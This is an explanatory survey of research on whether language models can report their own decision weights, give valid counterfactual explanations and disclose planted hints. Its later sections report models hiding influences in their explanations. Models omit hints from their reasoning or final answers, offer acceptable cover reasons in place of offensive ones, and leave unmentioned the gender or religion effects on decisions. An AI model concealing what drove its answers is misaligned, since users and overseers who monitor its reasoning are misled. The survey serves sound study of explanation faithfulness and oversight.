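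This is good evidence that the training taught something general. It is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than the first experiment, because native weights are not random. A model could report that Jean Valjean prefers cheaper cereal by guessing what people usually prefer, and the guess would often match its choices. The third experiment had no baseline like the untrained models' reports to show how accurate guessing alone would be.

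Some of the improvement may also come from learning how to answer. The report prompt asks how "heavily" the model weighted each attribute but does not explain what a negative number means. A model that avoids high rents might report +70 for rent, meaning that rent mattered a lot, while the regression gives −70. Fifty correct examples would teach the model what the sign means, and scores would rise for both old and new characters. Researchers could check this by explaining the sign in the prompt and measuring how much training still improved the scores.

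Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) later examined what models learn from such training in *Introspective Coupling*. They trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answer would change if part of the prompt, such as a hint, were removed. The training explanations all described the model's behaviour before training, but that behaviour changed during training. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched its new behaviour in 63 to 82 per cent of cases, depending on the task.

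This happened only when Guo and colleagues also trained the model to keep its behaviour close to the original. Without that constraint, its explanations fitted its old behaviour better than its new behaviour. This makes using target weights seem less worrying, because training on slightly outdated reports can still teach a model to describe its current behaviour. But the reports probably have to be close to the truth, and the tasks were quite different from choosing between products.

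Testing on new characters still uses the same model. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained many copies of a model, each to have a known behaviour, such as downplaying medical problems. They then trained a single add-on, a small set of extra parameters, to make any copy describe its own behaviour. They tested the add-on on copies that had not been used to train it. This is a more demanding test of whether training on reports generalises, because the add-on has to work on a model with a behaviour it was not trained on.

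### How well people report their own weights

People are the obvious comparison, and recent evidence about their ability to explain their choices is more favourable than Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study suggests. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between rental homes or between films, each described by nine attributes. The participants then reported how much they had cared about each attribute. As with the models, the researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices.

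For each person, the researchers correlated the nine reported weights with the nine estimated ones. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another and 0.57 for films. Before seeing the results, 147 decision scientists had predicted an average of 0.44 for homes, and only three predicted 0.80 or higher.

Plunkett and colleagues give 0.80 as the highest correlation observed in people and conclude that trained models are about as accurate. However, one of the human studies found 0.86, and the human and model figures are not directly comparable. The human figures average separate correlations for each person, whereas the model figures pool the weights of all the characters. Morris and colleagues also report a pooled measure, a standardised regression coefficient, which is closer to what Plunkett and colleagues calculated.

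| Who reported the weights | Average within each person | Pooled | Pooled, leaving out people who used one attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| People choosing homes, same pairs for everyone | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| People choosing homes, new pairs for each person | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| People choosing films | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o, before and after training on reports | – | 0.54, 0.74 | – |
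| GPT-4o mini, before and after training on reports | – | 0.50, 0.75 | – |

On the pooled measure, the models score close to people choosing films before training and match the best human result after it. The last column matters because about half the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute and could score a perfect correlation just by naming it, whereas nearly all the characters had several important weights.

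The conditions differed in ways that could favour either the people or the models. The people had just made 100 choices and could remember some of them, while the models had no choices in their context. But the people received no training in reporting weights, and the models' higher scores came after 50 worked examples. The models' accuracy seems to fall within the human range on tasks of this kind, but the comparison doesn't show that a model and a person know their own preferences equally well.

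Morris and colleagues also addressed Nisbett and Wilson's objection that people may only be guessing plausible causes. They showed each participant's choices to an observer and paid the observer for estimating the weights accurately. The observers' correlations were lower than the participants' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. People therefore seem to know something about their choices that an informed outsider does not. Morris and colleagues suggest introspection as the likely reason, but concede that people might also be drawing on memories of earlier choices or private theories about themselves.

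People did less well when asked how they had combined the attributes. Only about 40 per cent used the full weighted sum, and the others took shortcuts such as counting how many attributes favoured each home. Between 35 and 47 per cent identified their whole method correctly, compared with 17 per cent by chance. Plunkett and colleagues did not test whether the models could report how they combined the attributes. Their prompt supplied the form of the rule by asking for five weights, so a model that rejected every flat above a certain rent could not have reported doing so.

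### Where the reports come from

*Self-Interpretability* describes attribute weights as features of a model's internal processes, but *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) groups the experiment with studies of whether models can describe their own outputs, not the mechanisms behind them. The second reading seems safer. A model that correctly reports a weight of −40 for ceiling height has described how ceiling height affects its choices, so the report is faithful to its behaviour, but it doesn't explain how the model arrives at those choices.

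Even the behavioural knowledge may not come from the choice process. Fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices could make the model choose low ceilings on his behalf and, separately, give it a stored description, roughly "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings", that it retrieves when asked. A report based on that description would be accurate, because the same training examples produced both the description and the preference, but it would not draw on the preference itself.

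Plunkett and colleagues call their second round of fine-tuning "introspection training" because the prompt asks for introspection, but they take no position on whether any occurs. Singh and colleagues, who are sceptical of most claims about introspection in language models, say the experiment has strong controls against the model inferring the weights from the prompt. But they note that the model may be reporting stored knowledge about itself rather than monitoring its decisions as it makes them.

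*Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (Morris and Plunkett, 2025) points out that training cannot store a description for every situation a model might face, so stored self-knowledge may fail in unfamiliar ones. A report that depended on the preference itself could remain accurate there.

The third experiment leaves the matter open. The models had no fine-tuning on Jean Valjean's taste in cereal, so they could not have stored a description of it at that stage. But their original training had already given them a great deal of text about Jean Valjean, cereal and what people look for in a breakfast, and they could have used that knowledge once to choose and again, separately, to report.

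## Asking the model what would have changed its decision

Attribute weights describe how a model chooses across many pairs, but someone who asks about a single choice often wants to know what would have changed the model's answer. A reply to that question is a counterfactual explanation. Suppose a model judges that a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 is at high risk of heart disease. When a doctor asks what would have changed its answer, the model replies, "Had the blood pressure been 110, I would have said low risk."

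An experimenter can check this reply without knowing the model's decision rule by changing 135 to 110 and giving the revised case to the same model. If the answer is still high risk, the explanation was false.

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, used this check on chatbots. In their example, Llama 2 70B rejected a candidate for a senior software job. They then asked it to edit the résumé, in five words or fewer, so that it would accept the candidate. It changed a biology degree to a computer science degree, and in a separate session it accepted the edited résumé. The separate session is necessary because the first conversation contains a request for the opposite answer, and the model might give that answer only because of the request.

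A model can pass this check without any self-knowledge. Madsen and colleagues point out that its answers will be consistent if it imitates people well enough, both when it judges a résumé and when it edits one. Almost anyone would guess, for example, that a computer science degree helps. A failure is also hard to interpret, because a different prompt might have produced an edit that worked.

### Measuring the distance to the boundary

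A counterfactual explanation can be true and still uninformative. "I would have chosen flat B if flat A had cost £10,000 a month" is probably true of any model that considers rent at all. An explanation that gives the smallest change that would reverse the choice is much more informative. To check it, the experimenter has to know the model's decision boundary, which separates the inputs that get one answer from those that get the other.

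*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses three tasks small enough to try every possible input. In the first, the model predicts whether a US resident earns more than $50,000 a year, given their age and education. The 80 ages and 24 levels of education make 1,920 combinations, and each model made a prediction for all of them. In the second, the model predicts whether a house costs more than $1.5 million, given its floor area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors (1,600 combinations). In the third, it predicts heart disease from age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol (1,936 combinations). The predictions didn't have to be correct, because the researchers compared each explanation only with the model's own answers.

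The researchers tested seven models from 2024 and 2025: Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two DeepSeek-R1 models, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. After each prediction, they asked the model to revise the data so that it would have given the other answer. In one version of the request, they set no limit on the size of the change. In the other, they asked for the smallest change that would reverse the decision and explained how they would measure distance.

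Validity is the share of explanations that really do reverse the model's answer. To measure how large a change is, the researchers divide the change in each feature by that feature's range and average the results. For the income task, ages run from 17 to 96, a range of 79, and the 24 levels of education have a range of 23:

d = ½ × (change in age / 79 + change in education level / 23)

The minimal counterfactual is the input closest to the original that gets the other answer. Excess distance is how much further the model's suggestion is from the original than the minimal counterfactual is. The researchers average it over valid explanations only.

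Suppose a model predicts an income below $50,000 for a 30-year-old with an associate's degree, a two-year college qualification. The closest person it predicts to have an income above $50,000 is a 30-year-old with a bachelor's degree, one level higher. The table shows scores for three explanations the model might give.

| Suggested change | Distance | New answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 45, master's degree | ½ × (15/79 + 2/23) = 0.138 | Above | Valid, excess distance 0.117 |
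| Age 30, bachelor's degree | ½ × (0/79 + 1/23) = 0.022 | Above | Valid, excess distance 0 |
| Age 31, associate's degree | ½ × (1/79 + 0/23) = 0.006 | Below | Invalid |

The first suggestion overshoots the boundary by about 12 per cent of the largest distance possible in the task. The third is the smallest change, but it would not have changed the model's decision.

### Changes that were too large or too small

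The models' real explanations failed in the same two ways. The table gives averages over the seven models.

| Task | Validity, any change | Excess distance, any change | Validity, smallest change | Excess distance, smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 0.13 | 36% | 0.02 |
| House prices | 96% | 0.36 | 20% | 0.03 |
| Heart disease | 98% | 0.36 | 27% | 0.02 |

With no limit on the size of the change, every model except the two from DeepSeek gave valid answers at least 99 per cent of the time on every task. But these answers were often extreme. When o3 had to revise a house so that it would cost more than $1.5 million, in 46 per cent of cases it gave the largest house in the dataset, which had 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors.

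When the researchers asked for the smallest change, most explanations were false. On the income task, the share of valid explanations ranged from 10 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 70B to 67 per cent for Claude Sonnet 3.7. A doctor who relied on a false explanation might treat a patient's blood pressure until it reached the stated level and then find that the model's prediction had not changed.

The low excess distances in the last column make the models look more accurate than they were, because the average leaves out edits that failed to reverse the answer. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, typically made a tiny edit wherever it started, which works only if the original case was already close to the boundary. The share of all explanations that exactly match a minimal counterfactual is a stricter measure. It rose from 2.9 per cent with no limit to 14.9 per cent when the researchers asked for the smallest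 change, and no model exceeded 32 per cent on any task.

### Why the models missed

One possible reason is that the models could not calculate the distances. To test this, Mayne and colleagues gave each model a house and asked which of four others was closest to it. The three reasoning models were right at least 98 per cent of the time, compared with 58 to 72 per cent for the rest. Poor arithmetic may therefore have held back the weaker models. But o3 got every question right, and when asked for the smallest change, it still gave valid explanations in only 32 to 50 per cent of cases, depending on the task.

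The boundary appears stable enough from one run to the next for an explanation to describe it reliably. The researchers had o3 write 50 versions of the income question and gave them to Llama 3.3 70B at temperature 1. Llama's predictions were stable except in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91.4 per cent of its invalid explanations stayed invalid under all 50 versions. The trade-off between validity and small changes also persisted when the researchers reworded the request for an explanation and when they measured distance in three other ways.

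The remaining explanation is that the models did not predict their own answers, or predicted them badly. The researchers read 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning texts on the house task. The model reasoned about what makes houses expensive in general and never explicitly tried to predict its own response. They then gave it a six-step procedure that required it to propose a revision, predict how it would answer in a fresh window, adjust the revision and try at least five candidates. Validity rose only from 21.4 to 23.3 per cent, and many of the self-predictions seemed wrong.

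This last check used one model on one task, so it cannot show that language models are incapable of predicting themselves. The experiment was also hard for models that do not reason before answering, since they had to return only the revised data and could not compare candidates in writing. But the reasoning models could do so and were not consistently better.

Results are more favourable when models explain how they classify ordinary text. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models to edit texts so that their own classification would change. The texts were film reviews and pairs of sentences where the first may imply the second. Each doubling in model size added about 12 percentage points to the success rate. By contrast, the tabular experiment found no clear relationship between a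 model's general ability and its success.

The two experiments measure different things. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the original text survived, and they do not claim that any edit was the smallest possible. Almost any person would also replace "terrible" with "great" in a film review, so success may show that a model understands reviews, not that it can describe its own decision boundary. They also found that asking the models to identify the reasons for a classification before editing the text made the edits smaller and closer to the passages that people had marked as important, but the edits changed the classification less often. This prompt therefore produced edits that looked like better explanations to a human reader but were less faithful to the model.

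### Predicting a model from its explanation

An explanation can be useful even if it doesn't specify a boundary. "I chose it for the light" doesn't give the brightness at which the model would have switched to flat B, but it may still help someone predict other choices. Simulatability is the degree to which an explanation helps an observer predict a model's behaviour.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which Harry Mayne also led, measures this by comparing other models' predictions with and without the explanation. In both cases, the predictor sees the original question and answer. Mayne and colleagues used 7,000 pairs of questions about subjects such as heart disease, income, employees likely to resign and the moral dilemmas of self-driving cars. Except in the moral dilemmas, the two questions in each pair came from existing datasets and differed in at most two features. The researchers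 averaged the results from five predictor models.

The score, normalised simulatability gain, is the improvement in accuracy divided by the largest improvement possible:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

For GPT-5.2, the predictors were right 72.5 per cent of the time without explanations and 82.05 per cent with them. The improvement is 9.55 percentage points out of a possible 27.5, so the gain is 9.55 / 27.5, or 34.7 per cent. In 1,000 predictions, errors would fall from 275 to about 180. A gain of 100 per cent would mean the explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative gain means they made predictions worse.

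All 18 models had a positive gain overall. The table shows the lowest, the highest and three of the large commercial models.

| Model explaining itself | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
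| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

The smallest models did worst, but beyond a modest size, larger models were not reliably better. The subject of the questions mattered more than model size. The average gain was 42.8 per cent for questions about diabetes but only 6.0 per cent for the moral dilemmas. On those dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B's explanations produced a gain of −30.4 per cent. Explanations can therefore do harm on one subject without the overall score showing it.

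Randomness in the models' answers accounts for some of the remaining errors. The researchers sampled repeated answers and estimated that the highest possible gain was 77.8 per cent for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0 per cent for Gemma 3 27B. Both models had actual gains of about 35 per cent, so most of the shortfall had another cause.

### What the gain depends on

The prediction without an explanation is essential, because a predictor can often succeed by solving the task itself. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the output of text classifiers. They chose test cases half of which the classifier got wrong, so a predictor that always gave the correct category would score 50 per cent. Predictors that saw only a description of the task and the names of the categories scored above 70 per cent on several datasets, and adding explanations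 changed few of their predictions. Poché and colleagues recommend including extra cases that the model under study gets wrong, since these are harder to predict from general knowledge. With the flats, the equivalent would be pairs on which the model disagrees with most people.

The gain can also be low when an explanation is accurate, because it measures only what the explanation adds to a particular observer's baseline predictions. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trained a model to act in line with its stated rules. Predictors that could not see the rules became more accurate, rising from 73.0 to 78.5 per cent, which left less room for the rules to improve predictions. The gain can therefore fall even as a model becomes more consistent with its explanations.

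Some of the gain may also come from correcting the predictors' tendency to predict too many changes. Without explanations, the five predictors in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* predicted a different answer in 17 to 39 per cent of the cases where the first model's answer had stayed the same. Explanations reduced this to between 12 and 20 per cent. The two strongest predictors, which made this mistake least often, improved by about 5 percentage points, compared with 11 or 12 for the others.

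*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found a similar pattern with yes-or-no questions of general knowledge. Explanations raised a weaker model's prediction accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. They also improved human participants' predictions. But the size of the improvement depended heavily on how the researchers altered the questions, which makes scores from different experiments hard to compare.

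Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained two Qwen models to explain odd behaviour that had come up in realistic conversations. The explanations helped weak predictors, but strong predictors did worse with them than without them, because the explanations contained confident, specific counterfactuals that were often wrong.

### Explanations borrowed from other models

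If any sensible explanation would help a predictor, a positive gain would be weak evidence of self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer.

| Family | Gain with own explanations | Gain with borrowed explanations | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
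| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

A model's own explanations were better than another model's in every family, but another model's explanations still provided about nine-tenths of the gain. Most of the benefit therefore came from information that another capable model could supply.

In one case where the difference mattered, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon resign. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised her short time at the company, while Claude's emphasised a combination of her low salary, junior position, age and education. The researchers then looked at an employee with more education and a longer time at the company. All five predictors correctly anticipated GPT-5.2's answer for this employee when they used its own explanation, but all five got that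 answer wrong when they used Claude's.

Mayne and colleagues interpret the difference as evidence of privileged access. That seems too strong, because the borrowed explanations came from models explaining their own answers. Claude may have weighed the features differently from GPT-5.2. An outsider that had studied GPT-5.2's other choices might have matched GPT-5.2's explanation, so a fair test of privileged access needs a better-informed outsider. Mayne, Kang and colleagues also acknowledge in their summary of the study that the models may simply have learned facts about themselves during training.

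### How both results can hold

One study's title says that models don't know their own decision boundaries, while the other study makes a positive case for their explanations. An example with the flats shows that these conclusions are compatible.

Suppose a model follows the earlier rule of two points for each step of light, minus one point for each £50 of rent. It chooses flat A (light 5, rent £1,200) over flat B (light 2, rent £1,050) by three points and explains, "I chose it for the light, which matters more to me than a small difference in rent." A predictor then has to say which flat the model will choose after each of four changes to flat A.

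| Change to flat A | Model's choice | Prediction without explanation | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent rises to £1,250 | A | B | A |
| Rent rises to £1,300 | A | B | A |
| Light falls to 2 | B | B | B |
| Light falls to 1 | B | B | B |

Without the explanation, the predictor assumes that any disadvantage will make the model switch, and it is right half the time. With the explanation it is right every time, so the normalised gain is 100 per cent. The experimenter then asks the same model for the smallest rise in rent that would have made it choose flat B. The model's answer, £50, is wrong because the two flats tie at £1,350 and the model switches only above that. The model therefore gave an invalid counterfactual even though its explanation had helped the predictor as much as possible.

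The two studies differ in much the same way. In the prediction study, an explanation only has to indicate which features matter and roughly how much, and the predictor infers the model's answer from that. Its version of the income task also groups everyone aged 25 to 54 together, so an explanation gets no credit for giving the exact age at which the answer changes. In the boundary study, the model has to name a specific point, and an error of one year can make the explanation false.

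The two studies also had no models in common. Those in the prediction study are newer, so they might do better at finding their boundaries too. Researchers would have to give the same models both tests on the same data to find out.

### Choosing a measure

Validity matters most when someone will act on a threshold. A patient told that a blood pressure of 110 would change the prediction needs that to be true. If it is, excess distance shows whether the target was stricter than necessary. Both scores are needed because a model can get perfect validity by always suggesting an extreme change, or a very low excess distance by suggesting tiny changes that rarely work.

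Normalised simulatability gain is better suited to someone who has to anticipate how a model will treat similar cases, such as a manager who reviews a few of its hiring decisions and their explanations. The altered cases should resemble those the manager will face, and the predictor should be about as capable as the manager. The researcher should also report how often explanations mislead the predictor, because a high average gain is little protection when one bad decision can do serious harm.

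The score is harder to use as a training target. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) rewarded models for reasoning that helped a predictor anticipate their answers to altered questions. This improved predictions by 35 points when the alteration removed a planted hint, but by only 2 points for more general changes.

An experimenter with access to the model can often skip the explanation and run the altered case. Karvonen and colleagues did this when Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code and gave the wrong range for a random number. They suspected that the names "max" and "min" had caused the error. When they changed the names to "a" and "b", the error fell from 26 of 30 responses to one. A model's counterfactual explanation can suggest which change to try first, but the evidence comes from running the model again with that change.

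In the flats example, the experimenter can raise flat A's rent in £50 steps until the model switches to flat B, using a fresh context window for each step and showing the flats in both orders. The error is the rent the model named minus the rent at which it switched, so it is positive if the model overshot and negative if it fell short. Unlike excess distance, this error also covers invalid explanations and measures how far they missed.

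## Planting an influence and checking whether the model mentions it

A model's choice usually has several possible causes, and researchers can more easily work out which ones mattered if they add a cause themselves. Suppose a model chooses flat A over flat B. In a fresh context window, the researchers show it the same two listings with one extra line, "My colleague thinks flat B is better." The model now chooses flat B and explains that the rent is lower. But flat B's rent was lower in both prompts, so it cannot explain why the answer changed. Unless the switch was a fluke, the colleague's remark caused it, and the model's explanation left that out.

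In the full experiment, the experimenter asks many questions, each with and without the hint, and keeps the cases where the answer changed to the hinted option. The disclosure rate is the share of those cases in which the explanation mentions the hint. Cases where the answer stayed the same don't count, because the hint may have had no effect.

### Biased examples and planted hints

Turpin and colleagues (2023) introduced this design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Some prompts began with worked examples in which the correct answer was always "(A)", and others suggested an answer. When the pattern or suggestion pointed to a wrong answer, accuracy across 13 tasks fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The models wrote reasoning that supported the wrong answers without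 mentioning either influence.

Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. According to *Reasoning for No Reason*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of the study, the researchers added six types of hint to multiple-choice exam questions. Some were innocent, such as a professor's opinion or a symbol beside the right answers in worked examples. Others were improper, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. When a model used the hinted answer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent.

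### Answers that would have switched anyway

Some answers switch by chance, because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. If 200 answers switch to the hinted option and 60 of their explanations mention the hint, the disclosure rate is 60 / 200, or 30 per cent, before correcting for chance switches.

With four options, a model that changes its answer can switch to the hinted option or to one of two others. If 40 answers switched to those two, about 20 to each, then about 20 probably also switched to the hinted option by chance. The hint therefore caused about 180 switches, and the corrected rate is 60 / 180, or 33 per cent. Chen and colleagues used a similar correction.

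The correction matters more when the hint is weak. If 100 of the 200 switches happened by chance, the rate would double to 60 per cent. The correction assumes that every mention came from a case where the hint changed the answer. If the model had also mentioned the hint in all 20 chance switches, the true rate would be 40 / 180, or 22 per cent. The correction also assumes that chance switches spread evenly over the options, which is unlikely when the hint is correct, since a model that tries a question again may find the right answer by itself. Researchers can avoid the last problem by using wrong hints, and they can measure chance switching directly by repeating the question without a hint.

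### Disclosure in newer models

In a large follow-up, *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4 reviewed 10,276 cases in which a model had switched to the hinted answer and judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of them. The rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little relation to model size.

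These rates are much higher than those from 2025, but rates from separate studies cannot show whether disclosure has improved, because they can differ widely for nominally the same model. Young also retested DeepSeek-R1 and got 74.8 per cent, compared with Chen and colleagues' 39. Young's hints were more explicit, and the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. The company hosting the model may also have updated it.

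The scoring method alone can change the result. In a second method, Young counted any characteristic phrase, such as "the professor believes", as disclosure and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three models.

| What the hint told the model | Disclosure, Claude judge | Disclosure, phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
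| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods disagree most about the professor hint. Nearly all the reasoning texts passed the phrase test, but the Claude judge, which assessed whether the reasoning depended on the hint, accepted only about half. A model can mention a professor's opinion and then present its answer as the result of its own analysis. An experimenter therefore has to decide in advance whether a mention is enough or the explanation must give the hint as a reason.

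Comparisons within Young's study are safer because the method stays the same. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale disclosed the hint more often than the older DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3.5-27B disclosed it more often than the older QwQ-32B (68.3 against 56.3 per cent). However, these figures come mainly from the models' reasoning, which users may not read. When Young searched only the final answers for words related to the hint, DeepSeek-R1's answers contained them in 72.5 per cent of cases, but those of the newer DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so in only 5.3 per cent.

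Results from other developers don't show a general improvement either. Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested 11 recent models from six families. They measured how often each model followed a simple hint to a wrong answer without mentioning the hint, and subtracted how often it chose that answer with no hint. The difference was positive for every model, ranging from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5.

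### Three reasons for silence

A low disclosure rate does not show that a model is unable to explain itself. When it writes the explanation, the model may have no information about whether the hint mattered. It may have that information but leave it out, as someone explaining their choice of flat might not think to mention a colleague's remark. Or training may have discouraged it from giving reasons considered inappropriate, such as having copied a leaked answer.

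Follow-up questions can separate these possibilities. After the model chooses flat B, the experimenter asks an open question, "Why did you choose flat B?" In a separate copy of the conversation, the experimenter asks a direct question, "Would you have chosen flat B without my colleague's remark?" In a third copy, the experimenter adds that the model should report any influence, including one it ought to have ignored.

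| Reason for silence | Open question | Direct question | Direct question with permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model cannot tell | Omits the remark | Answers no better than chance | Answers no better than chance |
| It does not volunteer the information | Omits the remark | Answers correctly | Answers correctly |
| It treats the reason as inappropriate | Omits the remark | Denies the influence | Answers correctly |

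The direct question needs a control, because a model may agree with whatever the question implies. The experimenter should also ask the same question in cases where the model had already chosen flat B without the remark. Both sets of conversations contain a remark in favour of flat B and the answer "B", so the model cannot tell them apart just by noticing that the answer matches the remark. If it reports an influence in 80 per cent of the switched cases and 75 per cent of the others, it can barely distinguish them. If the figures are 80 and 20 per cent, it has useful information about what changed its answer, although it might have worked this out from how closely matched the flats were.

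### What follow-up questions have found

Small models rarely mention a planted influence when asked an open question about their answer. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, added a sentence to BIG-Bench Hard questions that named a wrong option as a domain expert's conclusion. This raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models. When asked why they had chosen it, three of the four models tested attributed the answer to the expert in at most 1.8 per cent of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4 per cent. Eftekharizadeh points out that this could be because the process that produces the explanation never uses the hint, or because it uses the hint without naming it.

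Comparing a model's reasoning with its final answer can show whether it mentioned the hint in one but not the other. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases where a model had given the hinted answer. These words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4 per cent of cases, in both the reasoning and the answer in 32.4 per cent, and in neither in 11.8 per cent. GPT-OSS-120B used them in 93 per cent of its reasoning texts but in none of its 819 answers. In most cases, then, the model had written about the hint and could have mentioned it to the user.

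This is weaker evidence that the models knew the hint had changed their answers. A model can discuss a professor's opinion without recognizing that the opinion affected its answer. Some of the search words, including "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", are also common in reasoning unrelated to a hint.

Repeated sampling can help show whether a model is able to mention a hint that it usually leaves out. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, generated 128 responses to each question and calculated the chance that, among a given number of responses that followed the hint, at least one would mention it. For Gemma 3 4B and the professor hint, this chance reached nearly 90 per cent with 16 responses, about what a model would reach if it mentioned the hint only 13 per cent of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 89 per cent). Gemma was therefore able to mention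 the professor but usually did not. When the hint was in the metadata or consisted of black squares beside the answers, extra responses made little difference, which would fit an inability to recognise the influence.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that models treat some reasons as inappropriate. The researchers asked three models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and inserted a reason for leaving out an obvious item into the models' reasoning. The reason for leaving out Einstein was either plausible (pseudoscientific groups had misused his name) or offensive (he was human and the model hated humans). The researchers then asked, "Why didn't you mention Einstein in your list?"

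| Model | Disclosed the plausible reason | Disclosed the offensive reason |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.2% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 70.9% | 17.9% |

Both reasons were in the same place and both usually changed the list, so we would not expect such a large difference if the models were merely unable to report them. Instead of the offensive reason, the models typically gave acceptable ones, such as wanting a range of scientific fields. The rates for DeepSeek-R1 probably understate its openness, because they appear to include lists where it had named the item anyway. It had named the item anyway in about 44 per cent of the plausible cases and 26 per cent of the offensive ones. If all its disclosures came from the other lists, the rates would be about 63 per cent for the plausible reason and 7 per cent for the offensive one, widening the contrast. Impropriety cannot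 be the whole explanation for Qwen3-8B, since it seldom disclosed the plausible reason either.

Instructions can also affect whether a model mentions an influence. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Stickland, 2026) found that asking models to focus on practical factors made them mention casual remarks less often, although the remarks still influenced their choices.

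### Whether the hints are too artificial

Zaman and Srivastava object that these experiments confuse an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. Every explanation leaves something out. In the flats example, the lower rent may have been a real reason for choosing flat B even though the colleague's remark changed the answer. If an explanation doesn't mention the hint, it has omitted a cause, but the reasons it gives aren't necessarily false. The omitted cause still matters most to someone who wants to know why the answer changed.

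Another objection is that a model can copy a hinted answer without reasoning, so there may be no relevant reasoning to write down. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that developers should ask whether a chain of thought contains enough information to monitor a model in practice, even if it omits some influences. METR compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad that models use for tasks requiring memory or planning.

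Dhoot and Hao tested this idea with hints that the models had to decode, for example by converting letters to numbers, adding them and finding the remainder after dividing by four. The models seldom followed these hints, and when they did, they generally wrote out the calculation. This suggests that models are more likely to disclose a hint when using it requires written work. However, the experiment cannot show whether the models ignored the harder hints because they could not decode them or because they were less inclined to use them. Many ordinary influences, such as an applicant's name, also need no decoding.

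In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for influences of this kind in decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. A language model read sample applications and proposed details that might affect the decision. The researchers then created two versions of each application that differed in one detail, gave both to the model under test, and checked whether its reasoning cited that detail. Across seven models, they found unmentioned effects of gender, ethnicity, religion, language skills and writing style. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion, but it cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the pairs where its decision changed.

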